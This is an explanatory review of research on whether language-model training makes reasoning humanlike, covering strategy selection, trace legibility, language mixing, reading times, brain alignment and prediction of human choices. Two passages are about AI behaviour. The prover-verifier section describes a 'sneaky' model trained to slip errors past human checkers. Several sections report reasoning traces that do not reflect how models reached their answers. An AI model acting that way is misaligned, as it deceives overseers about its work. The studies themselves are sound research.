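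There were two kinds of problem. In ordinary numbers, a calculation problem might be to start with 5, add 3 and double the sum. An unknown-number problem might be to find the number that gives 16 when you add 3 and double the sum. Forward reasoning applies the steps in the order given. This is easy for the calculation, but for the unknown number it means building the equation 2(x + 3) = 16 and solving it. Backward reasoning undoes the steps from the end, halving 16 and subtracting 3, which suits the unknown number but makes the calculation awkward.

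The researchers fine-tuned one version on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a random mixture. They then used reinforcement learning on harder problems, with a reward only for the right final answer. Accuracy on the harder problems was as follows:

| Methods taught | Before reward training | After, all problems | After, calculations | After, unknown numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
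| Forward only | 57% | 58% | 99% | 11% |
| Backward only | 25% | 51% | 12% | 96% |
| Both | 47% | 96% | 97% | 94% |

Before reward training, the model that could use both methods picked one at random for each problem. Over about 40 training steps, it switched to using forward reasoning for calculations and backward reasoning to find unknown numbers. Accuracy kept rising long after that, as the model got better at carrying out each method. The models that could use only one method never acquired the other.

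This is direct evidence for the selection view, at least on this task. The change in method came early and then levelled off, as that view predicts, and reward training produced no new method. But the model was small, the training was short, and the two methods came from the researchers rather than from records of people's work. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that longer training on difficult problems may produce new abilities.

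Whether such selection makes a model more humanlike depends on how people choose. Adults in the addition study rounded or split numbers more often when a sum had a carry, so they also fit the method to the problem. Reward training could make a model more like people if it taught the model to do the same. But in earlier experiments that Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite, reward training led models to use a single method or format for everything, and not always the best one. That would make them less like people who switch methods.

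The mix of training problems also affects how often a model uses each method. When 90% of the problems in reward training were calculations, about 90% of the model's solutions came to use forward reasoning. The model was only matching each method to its problem, but counting methods in the training outputs, instead of on a fixed set of problems, would have shown a strong shift towards forward reasoning.

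### Does the written method show the real one?

Labels based on written solutions are reliable only if the writing reflects how the model got its answer. For a sum as short as 47 + 38, a model could write "carry the 1" while its internal calculation combined remainders without carrying.

Beger and colleagues checked by hand and found that the models' grids followed from their stated rules in over 90% of the cases examined. But several rules can produce the same grid, so a model could still reach its answer one way and output a different rule that fits.

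The experiment with forward and backward reasoning provides stronger evidence that written steps can matter. Changing which method the model learned to write changed which problems it could solve. On unknown-number problems, the forward-only model's accuracy was 11% and the backward-only model's was 96%. If the model had calculated its answers without relying on the written steps, the choice of method should have made little difference. This argument works for problems too long to solve without writing, but is weaker for short ones.

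People's accounts of their methods can also be unreliable, so some researchers record people's actions instead. Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, logged every edit that 260 people made while filling in the grids of 75 ARC puzzles. They compared two people by dividing the number of edits both made by the number of distinct edits either made. If one person made edits a, b and c and the other made b, c and d, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.50. People's edits differed more on harder puzzles, though people often gave the same wrong answers. The measure ignores the order of edits, and two people with the same final grid will share many edits anyway. There is also no obvious way to apply it to a model that writes its grid row by row.

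Follow-up problems can show which method a solver used without relying on the solver's own explanation. Suppose the row of colors in the ConceptARC puzzle has the codes 2, 5 and 7, in that order. Choosing the middle color and applying Claude's rule both give 5. If the order is 5, 2, 7, the middle color is 2 but Claude's rule still gives 5, so the answer shows which rule the solver used.

For a similar purpose, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model got 63% of individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Some of the failures are probably mistakes in applying a correct rule, but others may come from rules that work only on certain grids.

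The models' internal activations clustered mainly by the operation a puzzle required, such as recoloring, removing or moving objects, and less by the concept its designers had in mind. Researchers could judge whether this is humanlike by asking people to sort the same puzzles and comparing their groups with the models' clusters.

When a comparison starts from the base model, tests based on answers are more practical than tests based on stated rules. A base model may not state its rule when asked, or may state it in a form that coders can't use, so labels for the early checkpoints could be missing or unreliable. Follow-up grids and puzzles with several right answers require only a readable answer.

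## Can people follow a model's reasoning?

Researchers can sort solutions by method only if they can follow them, and some reasoning traces are very hard to follow. Sullivan and Koller reproduce part of a trace from OpenAI's GPT-5 that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". A trace can be either legible (easy to follow) or humanlike without being both, even though people usually write so that others can understand them.

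### Ratings by people

The most direct method is to ask readers. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) used questions about which facts in a passage were true at the same time. It compared four kinds of trace: DeepSeek-R1's own, summaries of those, explanations written afterward, and traces from an algorithm that picked out the relevant facts. For each kind, 25 people read five examples and rated statements such as "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion" from 1 to 5.

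On that statement, R1's traces scored 3.46, the explanations 4.28, the summaries 4.54 and the algorithm's traces 4.84. Readers also found R1's traces the most mentally demanding. Yet when the researchers fine-tuned four smaller models on each kind of trace, R1's traces produced the highest accuracy in three of them.

Ratings like these need to be blind. Raters who know that a trace came from a late checkpoint may expect it to be strange, so researchers should hide the source of each trace and shuffle the order. Ideally, they should also hide whether the answer was right, since a trace may look clearer when its answer is correct.

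Researchers also need to report how well raters agree, and a correlation can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose one rater gives three traces 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is perfect, although the two never give the same score. Krippendorff's alpha, a common alternative, compares raters' disagreement about the same trace with the disagreement between scores drawn at random:

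α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

For numerical ratings, disagreement is the average squared difference between scores. The two scores for each trace differ by 1, so the observed disagreement is 1. Across all pairs of the six scores, the average squared difference is 2.2, so alpha is 1 − 1/2.2, or about 0.55.

### Tests of understanding

Readers may think they understand a trace when they don't, so researchers can also test them. One test is to show readers part of a trace and ask them to guess the final answer. Sullivan and Koller did this with language models as the readers, cutting traces at every tenth of their length. They withheld the problem so that readers couldn't solve it independently, and they counted a guess as right if it matched the trace's final answer, even when that answer was wrong. In one trace, Sarah spends 3 × $4 = $12 on notebooks and 2 × $2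 = $4 on pens. Readers could usually guess her total of $16 after seeing more than 60% of the trace.

Another test is to plant errors in some solutions and ask readers which solutions are correct. Suppose readers check 100 correct solutions and 100 flawed ones, and accept 90 of the correct ones and 60 of the flawed ones. They are right on 130 of the 200, or 65%. Reporting only their 90% accuracy on correct solutions would hide the 60 flawed ones they accepted. The time they take is also informative, but only alongside accuracy, because careless readers finish quickly too.

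These tests depend less on readers' opinions than ratings do, because each test has a known answer. Blinding readers still helps, especially when researchers time them, because a reader who expects nonsense may give up early.

### Language models as readers

Many studies replace human readers with language models, which are cheaper. For *CLORE* (2026), three models estimated what percentage of each trace was illegible or irrelevant, and the researchers averaged their estimates. The resulting figure combines two faults, because irrelevant text can still be legible. In *ReFIne* (2025), a model compared two traces for the same problem and chose the more readable one. It was told to ignore whether the mathematics was right.

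A model may rate a trace as clear that a person couldn't follow. Sullivan and Koller cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who compressed text until people couldn't read it and found that models could still use it. Like strategy labels, models' ratings need checking against people's, preferably at several checkpoints, since agreement on early traces may not hold for later ones.

### Mixed languages in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

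*DeepSeek-R1* gives the best-known account of reward training making a model's reasoning less legible. R1-Zero, which was trained without fine-tuning, sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and DeepSeek-AI also found its traces hard to read.

The remedy had two main parts. The first was the set of example traces that DeepSeek-AI used to start R1's training. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), these included some of R1-Zero's own traces, which human annotators had filtered and corrected. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI then added a reward for keeping to one language:

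language reward = words in the target language / all words in the trace.

A trace for an English problem would earn a reward of 0.95 if 190 of its 200 words were English. DeepSeek-AI reported that using this reward slightly reduced performance. The reward measures only the choice of language, so garbled English would earn the full reward.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, measured mixing in models from different stages of training. They used 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and ignored mathematical notation when counting switches:

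| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a switch | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.8% | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Automatically checked answers | 77.4% | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Automatically checked answers | 29.2% | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human preferences | 8.4% | 0.08% |
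| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Automatically checked answers | 10.9% | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Automatically checked answers, with a language reward | 27.1% | 0.38% |

With English prompts, none of these models switched languages on more than 0.6% of problems. With Chinese prompts, R1 switched on more problems than R1-Zero, which seems to contradict DeepSeek-AI's account. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token. However, R1 wrote a smaller share of its text in the other language (last column), and that share is what the language reward targets.

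Li and colleagues also examined checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of another model, Tina-Open-RS1, and found that it mixed languages more as training continued. Answers that mixed languages tended to earn more reward than other answers to the same question, so training made mixing more likely.

To test whether mixing languages helps, the researchers stopped QwQ-32B-Preview from producing English words when it answered in Chinese. Its accuracy on the 500 problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, but the same restriction improved its accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. Mixing therefore helps on some problems and hurts on others, though the restriction itself may have done harm by forcing the model to write words it would rarely choose.

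*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that models mix languages more on harder tasks, though their final answers mostly stay in the language of the question. Researchers who give later checkpoints harder problems could therefore find more mixing even if training had no effect on it.

### Other effects of reward training

A trace can be hard to read for reasons other than mixed languages. In Sullivan and Koller's experiment, Llama and Gemma models trained by reward produced less legible traces than those trained by imitation. The reward-trained models were also less accurate, and poor reasoning might be harder to follow whatever the training method, so the researchers also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. On their summary score, negative values mean that the reward-trained traces were less legible. The score was −0.24 for Llama and −0.17 for Gemma with the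 best checkpoints, and −0.28 and −0.18 with the matched ones, so lower accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

Other copies of the same model then served as readers. Copies of Llama or Gemma trained separately with rewards followed one another's traces less well than copies trained by imitation. Each reward-trained copy seems to have developed its own writing habits, so human readers may have no single machine style to learn.

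*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found a smaller effect. Legibility, as rated by a model, fell by 2.1 points when training rewarded only correct answers and rose by 1.5 points when it rewarded traces for reflecting how the model reached its answer. These changes are small on a scale where one trained model averaged 94.1.

Comparisons between finished models give less consistent results. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two small models partial traces from 12 larger ones and measured how often the small models reached the right answer. According to the abstract, the highest-performing models' traces ranked lowest. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, did rank 11th, but Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which were close behind GPT-OSS-20B in accuracy, ranked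 first and third. Across all the models, the correlation between accuracy and usefulness to the small models was only −0.39.

R1 ranked high even though people rated its traces poorly. These results don't conflict, because the two studies compared R1's traces with different alternatives. A long trace that spells out every step could help a small model finish a problem and still exhaust a person reading it.

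Hard-to-read passages may also be useful to the model that writes them. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose, who found apparently nonsensical passages in otherwise valid traces from leading reasoning models. Removing those passages considerably reduced the models' performance.

### A chess model before and after reward

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through two stages of chess training. They first fine-tuned one version mainly to name the best move immediately, and another mainly to predict the best play for the next four to six moves, counting each side's moves separately. They fine-tuned a third version on both tasks, one after the other. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning, using a chess engine to supply the correct answers.

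The researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B to score the traces from 1 to 10 for how effective and efficient the reasoning was and whether it matched the chosen move. They also checked whether the moves mentioned in the traces were legal. Move quality is the rank of the chosen move among all legal ones, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each cell shows the result before and after reinforcement learning:

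| Main fine-tuning | Reasoning score | Mentioned moves that were legal | Move quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 5.0 → 2.2 | 48% → 83% | 0.62 → 0.82 |
| Sequence of moves | 4.9 → 5.1 | 48% → 88% | 0.60 → 0.75 |
| Both | 5.1 → 4.8 | 47% → 90% | 0.58 → 0.83 |

The model trained on single moves played much better after reward training, but its traces often had little to do with its moves. One trace is easy to read but doesn't explain the move that followed. The model considered moving the king to f2 and making better use of the rooks, then played b2b3, which it hadn't mentioned.

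Training on sequences seems to have kept the reasoning score from falling in the larger runs. The score fell in all nine smaller runs, including the two that concentrated on sequences, so the benefit may depend on the amount of training. The scores are also uncertain. Two of the researchers graded samples of traces blind, and their total scores correlated with the model's at 0.57 and 0.39. Readability wasn't one of the three criteria, so the study doesn't show whether the traces became harder to read.

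### Rewarding legibility

Developers can also reward legibility directly. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small "verifier" model to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" model for incorrect solutions that it accepted. They then trained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the cycle.

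The researchers also asked people to check solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately and the sneaky model's less accurately. This is good evidence that training against a small model can make correct solutions easier for people to check, but the same process taught the sneaky model to write errors that people missed.

Training one model to write solutions that are both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate, a loss some researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check. Legibility appeared to improve without a loss of accuracy, though the researchers have yet to measure the improvement with human readers. The rewritten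 solution wouldn't show whether the solver had worked in a humanlike way, because a different model wrote it.

### Why legible and humanlike differ

Textbook proofs have the same limitation. To prove that the first n odd numbers add up to n², a textbook might note that the next odd number is 2n + 1, and that n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)². So if the rule holds for one value of n, it holds for the next, and it holds for n = 1. A student can follow every step without learning how anyone thought of n². The discoverer may have added up a few cases and noticed 1, 4, 9 and 16, or arranged dots in a square. A model that writes out this proof could have found the formula in either way, or remembered it.

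Human reasoning can also be illegible. Asked whether 4,000,003 is the sum of two square numbers, a mathematician might write only "no, mod 4". That is a complete argument to another mathematician, who knows that every square leaves a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 4, so two squares can't add up to a number that leaves 3. A beginner would probably find the note meaningless. Someone who reads only English might likewise be lost in a trace that a reader of English and Chinese follows easily. A legibility score therefore depends on who reads the trace.

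Even a trace that reads like a person's working may not have produced the answer. Sullivan and Koller tested this by replacing each trace with a different one and measuring how far the probability of the original answer fell. In the reward-trained models, it fell by an average of about 0.9 for Qwen but only about 0.4 for Gemma. Both models used their traces, but Gemma's answers seem to have depended on them less. The chess model's answers could apparently improve without depending much on its traces.

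A fall in legibility during training is weak evidence that a model's method has changed, since the model could keep its method and start writing in shorthand. To show that the traces had become less humanlike, researchers would need to compare them with records of people thinking aloud on the same problems. Those records contain false starts and half-finished sentences, and might also score poorly next to a tidy summary. Bhambri and colleagues didn't include any such records, so R1's low ratings don't show that its traces are harder to follow than a person's unedited thoughts.

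## Do reading times and brain recordings track training?

People have little conscious control over how long their eyes rest on each word, and none over how their brains respond to it. Researchers can record both and test how well a language model predicts them. The model only has to process a text, not answer questions or explain anything, so researchers can test even very early checkpoints. They have used this to plot in detail how well a model predicts these recordings over a single training run, though most of these curves cover only pretraining.

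### Surprisal

Readers tend to slow down at words they didn't expect. To measure how unexpected a word is, researchers use its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a language model gives it:

surprisal(w) = −log₂ p(w | preceding words).

If "moon" has a probability of 1/2 after "The rocket landed on the", its surprisal is 1 bit. If "roof" has a probability of 1/64, its surprisal is 6 bits. According to surprisal theory, the difficulty of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal, so "roof" should take a reader six times as much extra effort as "moon".

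Long and rare words also slow readers down, and they tend to have high surprisal. To separate these effects, researchers fit two regressions to the same reading times. One uses baseline features such as word length and frequency, and the other adds surprisal. The measure of fit is the improvement in log-likelihood, which is higher when a regression makes the observed times more probable:

ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it.

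For n words and normally distributed errors, ΔLL equals n/2 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the unexplained variance without surprisal and with it. If a corpus has 10,000 words and one checkpoint's surprisals remove 1% of the unexplained variance, ΔLL is about 50. If a later checkpoint's surprisals remove only 0.8%, ΔLL is about 40 and the fit has worsened. The total grows with the number of words, so researchers can compare checkpoints on one corpus but can't compare totals from corpora of different sizes.

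### An early peak in pretraining

Goodkind and Bicknell reported in 2018 that the better a language model predicted text, the better its surprisals fit human reading times, and that this relationship was linear. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the opposite among larger models. The larger models gave lower surprisals to names, nouns and adjectives, and departed further from human reading patterns. After "the physicist Subrahmanyan", for example, a large model might give "Chandrasekhar" a probability of 0.98, a surprisal of 0.03 bits, while a small model might give it 0.001, or 10 bits. Most readers would slow down at the name, so the small model would predict their reading times better.

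In 2023, Oh and Schuler found the same reversal within training runs. They used Pythia, a family of models whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. The models' fit to reading times improved until about 2 billion tokens of training and then worsened, even though the models kept getting better at predicting text. The full runs covered about 300 billion tokens, so the fit peaked in the first 1% of training.

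In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) suspected that the peak depends on a change inside the model rather than on a fixed amount of text. Language models contain attention heads, components that control which earlier words influence the next prediction. Specialized heads appear quite suddenly early in pretraining. Some of them, called induction heads, support copying. If "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared, an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Other heads link grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its subject.

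To detect induction heads, Aoyama and Wilcox gave each model a random sequence of 50 tokens followed by a copy of it. For each token in the second copy, they measured how much attention went to the token that followed it in the first copy. They dated the change to the first checkpoint at which this score, or a similar one for grammatical links, passed a threshold. Besides testing the Pythia models, they trained small GPT-2 models with at most two layers and varied the amount of text per update, which changed when the heads appeared.

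For three of the four collections of reading times, models fit the data best at about the point in training when the new heads appeared, although the amount of training text before that point varied between models by three orders of magnitude. The exception was MECO, an eye-tracking collection with known errors in its data. The results are good evidence against a fixed peak at 2 billion tokens, but they don't show that the heads cause the decline in fit after the peak.

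If the heads directly worsened the fit, switching them off should restore it. Aoyama and Wilcox tested this by switching off each head in turn, in five models at five checkpoints each. In one Pythia model at 2 billion training tokens, removing heads that copied more tended to improve the fit to one corpus more (r = 0.70). Elsewhere the correlation was often weak or reversed, and none of the correlations remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

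They then trained two-layer models with a penalty on one of the two attention patterns, to stop the specialized heads from forming. Models with a penalty on grammatical attention tended to fit reading times better at the end of training than models without a penalty. On the Natural Stories corpus, the stronger of two such penalties kept the fit improving past the point where it would normally fall. Penalties on copying had mixed effects, and on MECO they made the final fit worse. The fit still declined somewhat in many of the models.

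This suggests that the change contributes to the decline, but the grammatical penalty also lowered the models' scores on a test of grammar. The models fit reading times better partly because they failed to learn some grammar that readers know. Aoyama and Wilcox call their results "somewhat inconclusive" on what causes the decline, and suspect that memorization later in training plays a part. Their small models trained for 10 billion tokens on a sample of 1 billion, and this repetition could have encouraged memorization.

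Limits on human memory may also help explain the declining fit. Kuribayashi and colleagues found in 2022 that models fit reading times better when they had access to only a few preceding words, and later studies improved the fit by giving recent words more weight. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title, since n-gram models predict each word from just the last few. A model limited in this way would be very poor at solving problems. If *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) is right, the declining fit may reflect large models' final probabilities more than their internal processing.

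Other measures of reading can move in the opposite direction. For example, OLMo-7B's order of difficulty on garden-path sentences became more like people's as pretraining went on.

### How a brain-alignment score works

A brain-alignment score uses a model's internal activations instead of its output probabilities. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, calculated it in roughly these steps:

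1. People read or listen to a text while researchers record activity in the brain's language network, a set of regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Most recordings use functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels.
2. The model processes the same text, and the researchers save its activations. They keep only a fixed number of units, chosen because they also respond more to sentences than to made-up words.
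3. For each voxel, they fit a ridge regression from the activations x to the recorded activity y. This finds the weights w that minimize Σ(y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖². The penalty λ keeps the weights small. Without it, a regression with more activations than sentences could match every recording it was fitted to and still predict new ones badly.
4. They use the weights to predict activity for stories or topics left out of the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the real recordings.
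5. They divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, which they estimate by predicting one person's brain activity from other people's, and then average the results over several sets of recordings.

The last step can make small differences look large. The table shows five sets of recordings, with scores for SmolLM2-360M, a small model trained on 4 trillion tokens:

| Recordings | Noise ceiling | Final score |
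|---|---|---|
| Reading short passages | 0.09 and 0.14 (two experiments) | 1.05 |
| Reading separate sentences | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Reading word by word, with electrodes on the brain | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Listening to adapted tales | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Listening to other spoken stories | 0.18 | 0.05 |

The five scores average 0.54, but none of them is close to that. For short passages, the model scored above the ceiling, so the ceiling is probably too low. A change of 0.01 in the raw correlation would change the score by about 0.12 in one of the short-passage experiments but by only 0.02 for separate sentences.

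### Brain alignment across pretraining

AlKhamissi and colleagues measured brain alignment at 34 checkpoints of Pythia models in eight sizes, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Alignment stayed near the untrained level until about 128 million tokens, rose sharply to a peak at around 8 billion tokens, and then leveled off. The curve had a similar shape at every size they plotted.

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules, from functional competence, which includes using language to reason. In the Pythia models, brain alignment followed scores on grammar tests more closely than scores on tests of world knowledge and commonsense reasoning, which kept rising after alignment had leveled off. This suggests that brain alignment reflects formal competence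 more than functional competence.

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) supports this interpretation with another measure, the gap between how well a model's activations predict activity in the left and right halves of the brain. The gap appeared between 5 and 13 billion training tokens, just as the model began to write well-formed prose. The model's scores on school mathematics and commonsense reasoning didn't follow the same pattern.

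Later in pretraining, between 250 billion and 4 trillion tokens, SmolLM2's average score stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 with no clear trend. Scores on the individual sets varied much more. The electrode score, for example, fell from 0.84 to 0.55 and later returned to 0.84. A fall of a few hundredths between two checkpoints would therefore be weak evidence of drift.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also compared brain alignment with how closely the models' surprisals tracked reading times from 180 people. The two rose together until about 2 billion tokens. The relationship then faded, and in larger models it became negative. They conclude that models outgrow human language processing and come to rely on different mechanisms. However, they did not account for word length and frequency when correlating surprisals with reading times, so part of the change may come from those features. The disagreement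 between the two measures still matters, because brain recordings alone would show a plateau even where reading times might show drift.

### Instruction tuning

Researchers disagree about whether instruction tuning affects brain alignment. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (Aw, Montariol and colleagues, 2023) compared 8 base models with 17 tuned versions from the T5 and LLaMA families. Tuning raised brain alignment by 6.2% on average but generally did not improve the fit to reading times.

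They also provided rare evidence from within a fine-tuning run by tracking brain alignment while they trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on example instructions and answers. Alignment rose gradually over the run. It also rose, but by less, when they removed the instructions from the same examples, so part of the gain came from training on more text.

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing alignment of large language models with language processing*, found no effect of instruction tuning on how well models predict eye movements and brain activity during reading. They used a public dataset from 50 people reading science articles, and tested whether a model's attention to earlier words predicted readers' glances back at those words and their brain activity. Larger models predicted both better, but tuned models with 7 or 13 billion parameters did no better than base models of the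 same size.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Gao and colleagues used attention patterns, while Aw and colleagues used activations. Most of Gao and colleagues' tuned models were versions of LLaMA, and Aw and colleagues also found little or no gain for some larger models, including LLaMA ones, which they suggest were already close to the noise ceiling. *Larger language models better align with the reading brain* (Nastase, 2025), a commentary on Gao and colleagues' study, cites Aw and colleagues and a 2024 study by Kuribayashi and colleagues as earlier work that had left the question unclear.

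Researchers also disagree about the effect of model size. Aw and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between brain alignment and the logarithm of model size. But larger models have more activations, which gives a regression more predictors. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of units from every model, larger models lost their advantage, and alignment declined between 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Nastase points to other studies in which larger models kept their advantage after such a correction. This dispute matters less within a single training run, since every checkpoint has the same number of activations.

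None of the models in these comparisons had been trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. One of Aw and colleagues' models had been trained on human preferences, but a single model isn't enough to establish how reward affects the score. The studies therefore provide no direct evidence about reasoning models.

### Changing brain alignment on purpose

In March 2026, Merlin and Toneva, in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, tested whether brain alignment matters for language ability by changing it directly. They used three small models (BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B) and recordings of people reading a Harry Potter chapter or stories from a radio show. For each model, they made three fine-tuned versions:

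- **Misaligned:** the training pushed the model's activations to predict the recordings badly, while preserving its ability to predict text.
- **Preserved:** the procedure was the same, but the researchers shuffled the brain images so that they no longer matched the text.
- **Brain-tuned:** the training pushed the activations to predict the recordings better.

They then tested the versions on more than 200 language datasets, covering grammar, meaning and simple reasoning. The misaligned versions did worse overall than the preserved ones. The difference was clear for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it was not quite significant with the Harry Potter recordings (p = 0.055), and the results with the radio stories were inconsistent. The brain-tuned versions did better than the preserved ones in every setting, but the original models sometimes did better than the brain-tuned ones.

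Merlin and Toneva's conclusion that brain alignment is necessary for language ability may be too strong. Activations that predict brain recordings probably also carry information about grammar and meaning, and removing that information would hurt language tasks whether or not its resemblance to the brain mattered. Shuffled brain images have little real connection to the text, so the version that preserved brain alignment probably lost less information of any kind. A stronger control would remove an equal amount of information that is useful for language but unrelated to the recordings.

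The experiment still shows that brain alignment can change while text prediction stays about the same, so two checkpoints that predict text equally well may have different brain scores.

### How much of the score is about language?

In 2024, Feghhi and colleagues argued against relying too heavily on brain scores, partly because very simple features could produce a good score. Longer sentences may cause more brain activity, and neighboring sentences may give similar recordings because they share a topic. If a regression can recover a sentence's length and position from a model's activations, it may predict the recordings well even if the model and the brain process language quite differently.

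AlKhamissi and colleagues found that trained models' raw scores halved when they held out whole topics for testing instead of random sentences. A random split can put sentences from the same passage in both the fitting and test data. Even with whole topics held out, untrained models with random weights had about half the alignment of trained ones. Adding information about word position improved the untrained models' alignment, which suggests that position contributes to the score, but this doesn't show how much of a trained model's score comes from length and position.

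There are reasonable replies to this criticism. Leaving out whole topics removes the advantage of shared passages, and scores fell when the researchers gave trained models random tokens instead of the real text. Pythia's alignment with an early visual area of the brain barely changed during training, while its alignment with the language network rose. Sentence lengths and positions are the same at every checkpoint, so they can't explain this rise unless the model learns to represent them better. To test that possibility, researchers could fit length and position first and then measure what each checkpoint's activations add, as they do for reading times.

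### From reading to problem solving

Even a perfect brain-alignment score for the language network might be weak evidence of how a model solves problems. That network responds far more to language than to arithmetic, and people with brain damage confined to language areas can lose much of their language and still do mathematics. Reward training could therefore greatly change how a model solves problems without changing its brain-alignment score.

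Logical reasoning depends more on another set of brain regions, the multiple-demand network. AlKhamissi and colleagues expect alignment with this network to follow models' reasoning ability more closely than it follows their grammar, but they couldn't test this with existing recordings. Most experiments on the network compare a block of hard problems with a block of easy ones, which gives one measurement per block. Comparing people with a model would require a separate measurement for each problem, such as 47 + 38 and 147 + 255.

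Such recordings would also be harder to match with a model's activations. In reading studies, people and the model read the same words in the same order. When solving a problem, one person may add in columns, another may round, and a model may write a long trace with false starts. Researchers would have to decide which part of the trace to match with which part of the recording, and the alignment score could depend on that choice.

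## Which trained models best predict people in psychology experiments?

Researchers can compare a model with people's choices in experiments more easily than with brain recordings. When a participant presses a key, researchers can check how much probability the model gave to that key. This works for almost any experiment that can be described in words, so they can compare base models with their post-trained versions across hundreds of tasks.

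### How an experiment becomes a score

Researchers first rewrite each participant's session as plain text. In one experiment used by Binz and colleagues, people judged whether compound words exist in English. One participant's transcript begins with instructions to press E for a real word and R for an invented one, then lists each word with the key the participant pressed. This participant pressed R for "bunkpunk", E for "bloodshed" and, mistakenly, R for "seaplane".

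The model reads the transcript up to each key press, including the person's earlier answers. If it gives probability p to the key the person pressed, the score for that response is −ln p. The average over all the person's responses is the negative log-likelihood, and lower values mean better prediction. Predictions of the instruction text don't count toward the score.

Suppose a participant chooses ten times between two slot machines and picks the left one 7 times and the right one 3 times, in no predictable order. The table shows the scores of four models, each of which gives the left machine the same probability every time:

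| Probability given to the left machine | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 1.39 |

The second model does best because its probabilities match how often the participant chose each machine. No model that gives a constant probability could score below 0.61 here, so a score well above zero can still be good. The last model favors the same machine as the second but scores much worse than a coin toss would (0.69), because each choice of the other machine adds 4.6 to its total.

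### Base models and their post-trained versions

Psych-201, a collection by Binz and colleagues, has transcripts from 208,021 participants, who gave about 25.9 million responses. Researchers contributed the data after a public call. The collection includes hundreds of experiments on gambling, learning from rewards, economic games, moral dilemmas, memory, logic and language. Some of the experiments studied children or compared countries.

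Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The models came from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. For each experiment, the researchers compared a post-trained model with its base model using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Post-trained models predicted people worse by an average d of 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. The best predictor overall was the base version of Qwen2.5-72B.

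By the usual convention, even a d of 0.2 is small. If the scores were normally distributed, a random score from the reasoning model would be worse than a random score from its base model about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

The convention may make the effect look smaller than it is, though. Some human responses are much harder to predict than others, which increases the standard deviation and so lowers d. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned a model on human choices and lowered its negative log-likelihood from 0.58 to 0.44, which gave a d of only 0.20. If the scores in Psych-201 vary about as much, a d of 0.14 is a difference of about 0.10 in negative log-likelihood per response. The probability of each human response would then fall by about a tenth on average, and a session of 100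 responses would become about 22,000 times less probable.

The figure for reasoning models combines several kinds of training, so it can't show whether training on imitation, human preferences or automatically checked answers caused the loss. The models also had to predict each response without first writing a reasoning trace, so the test doesn't show how accurate their predictions are when they reason first, as they usually do.

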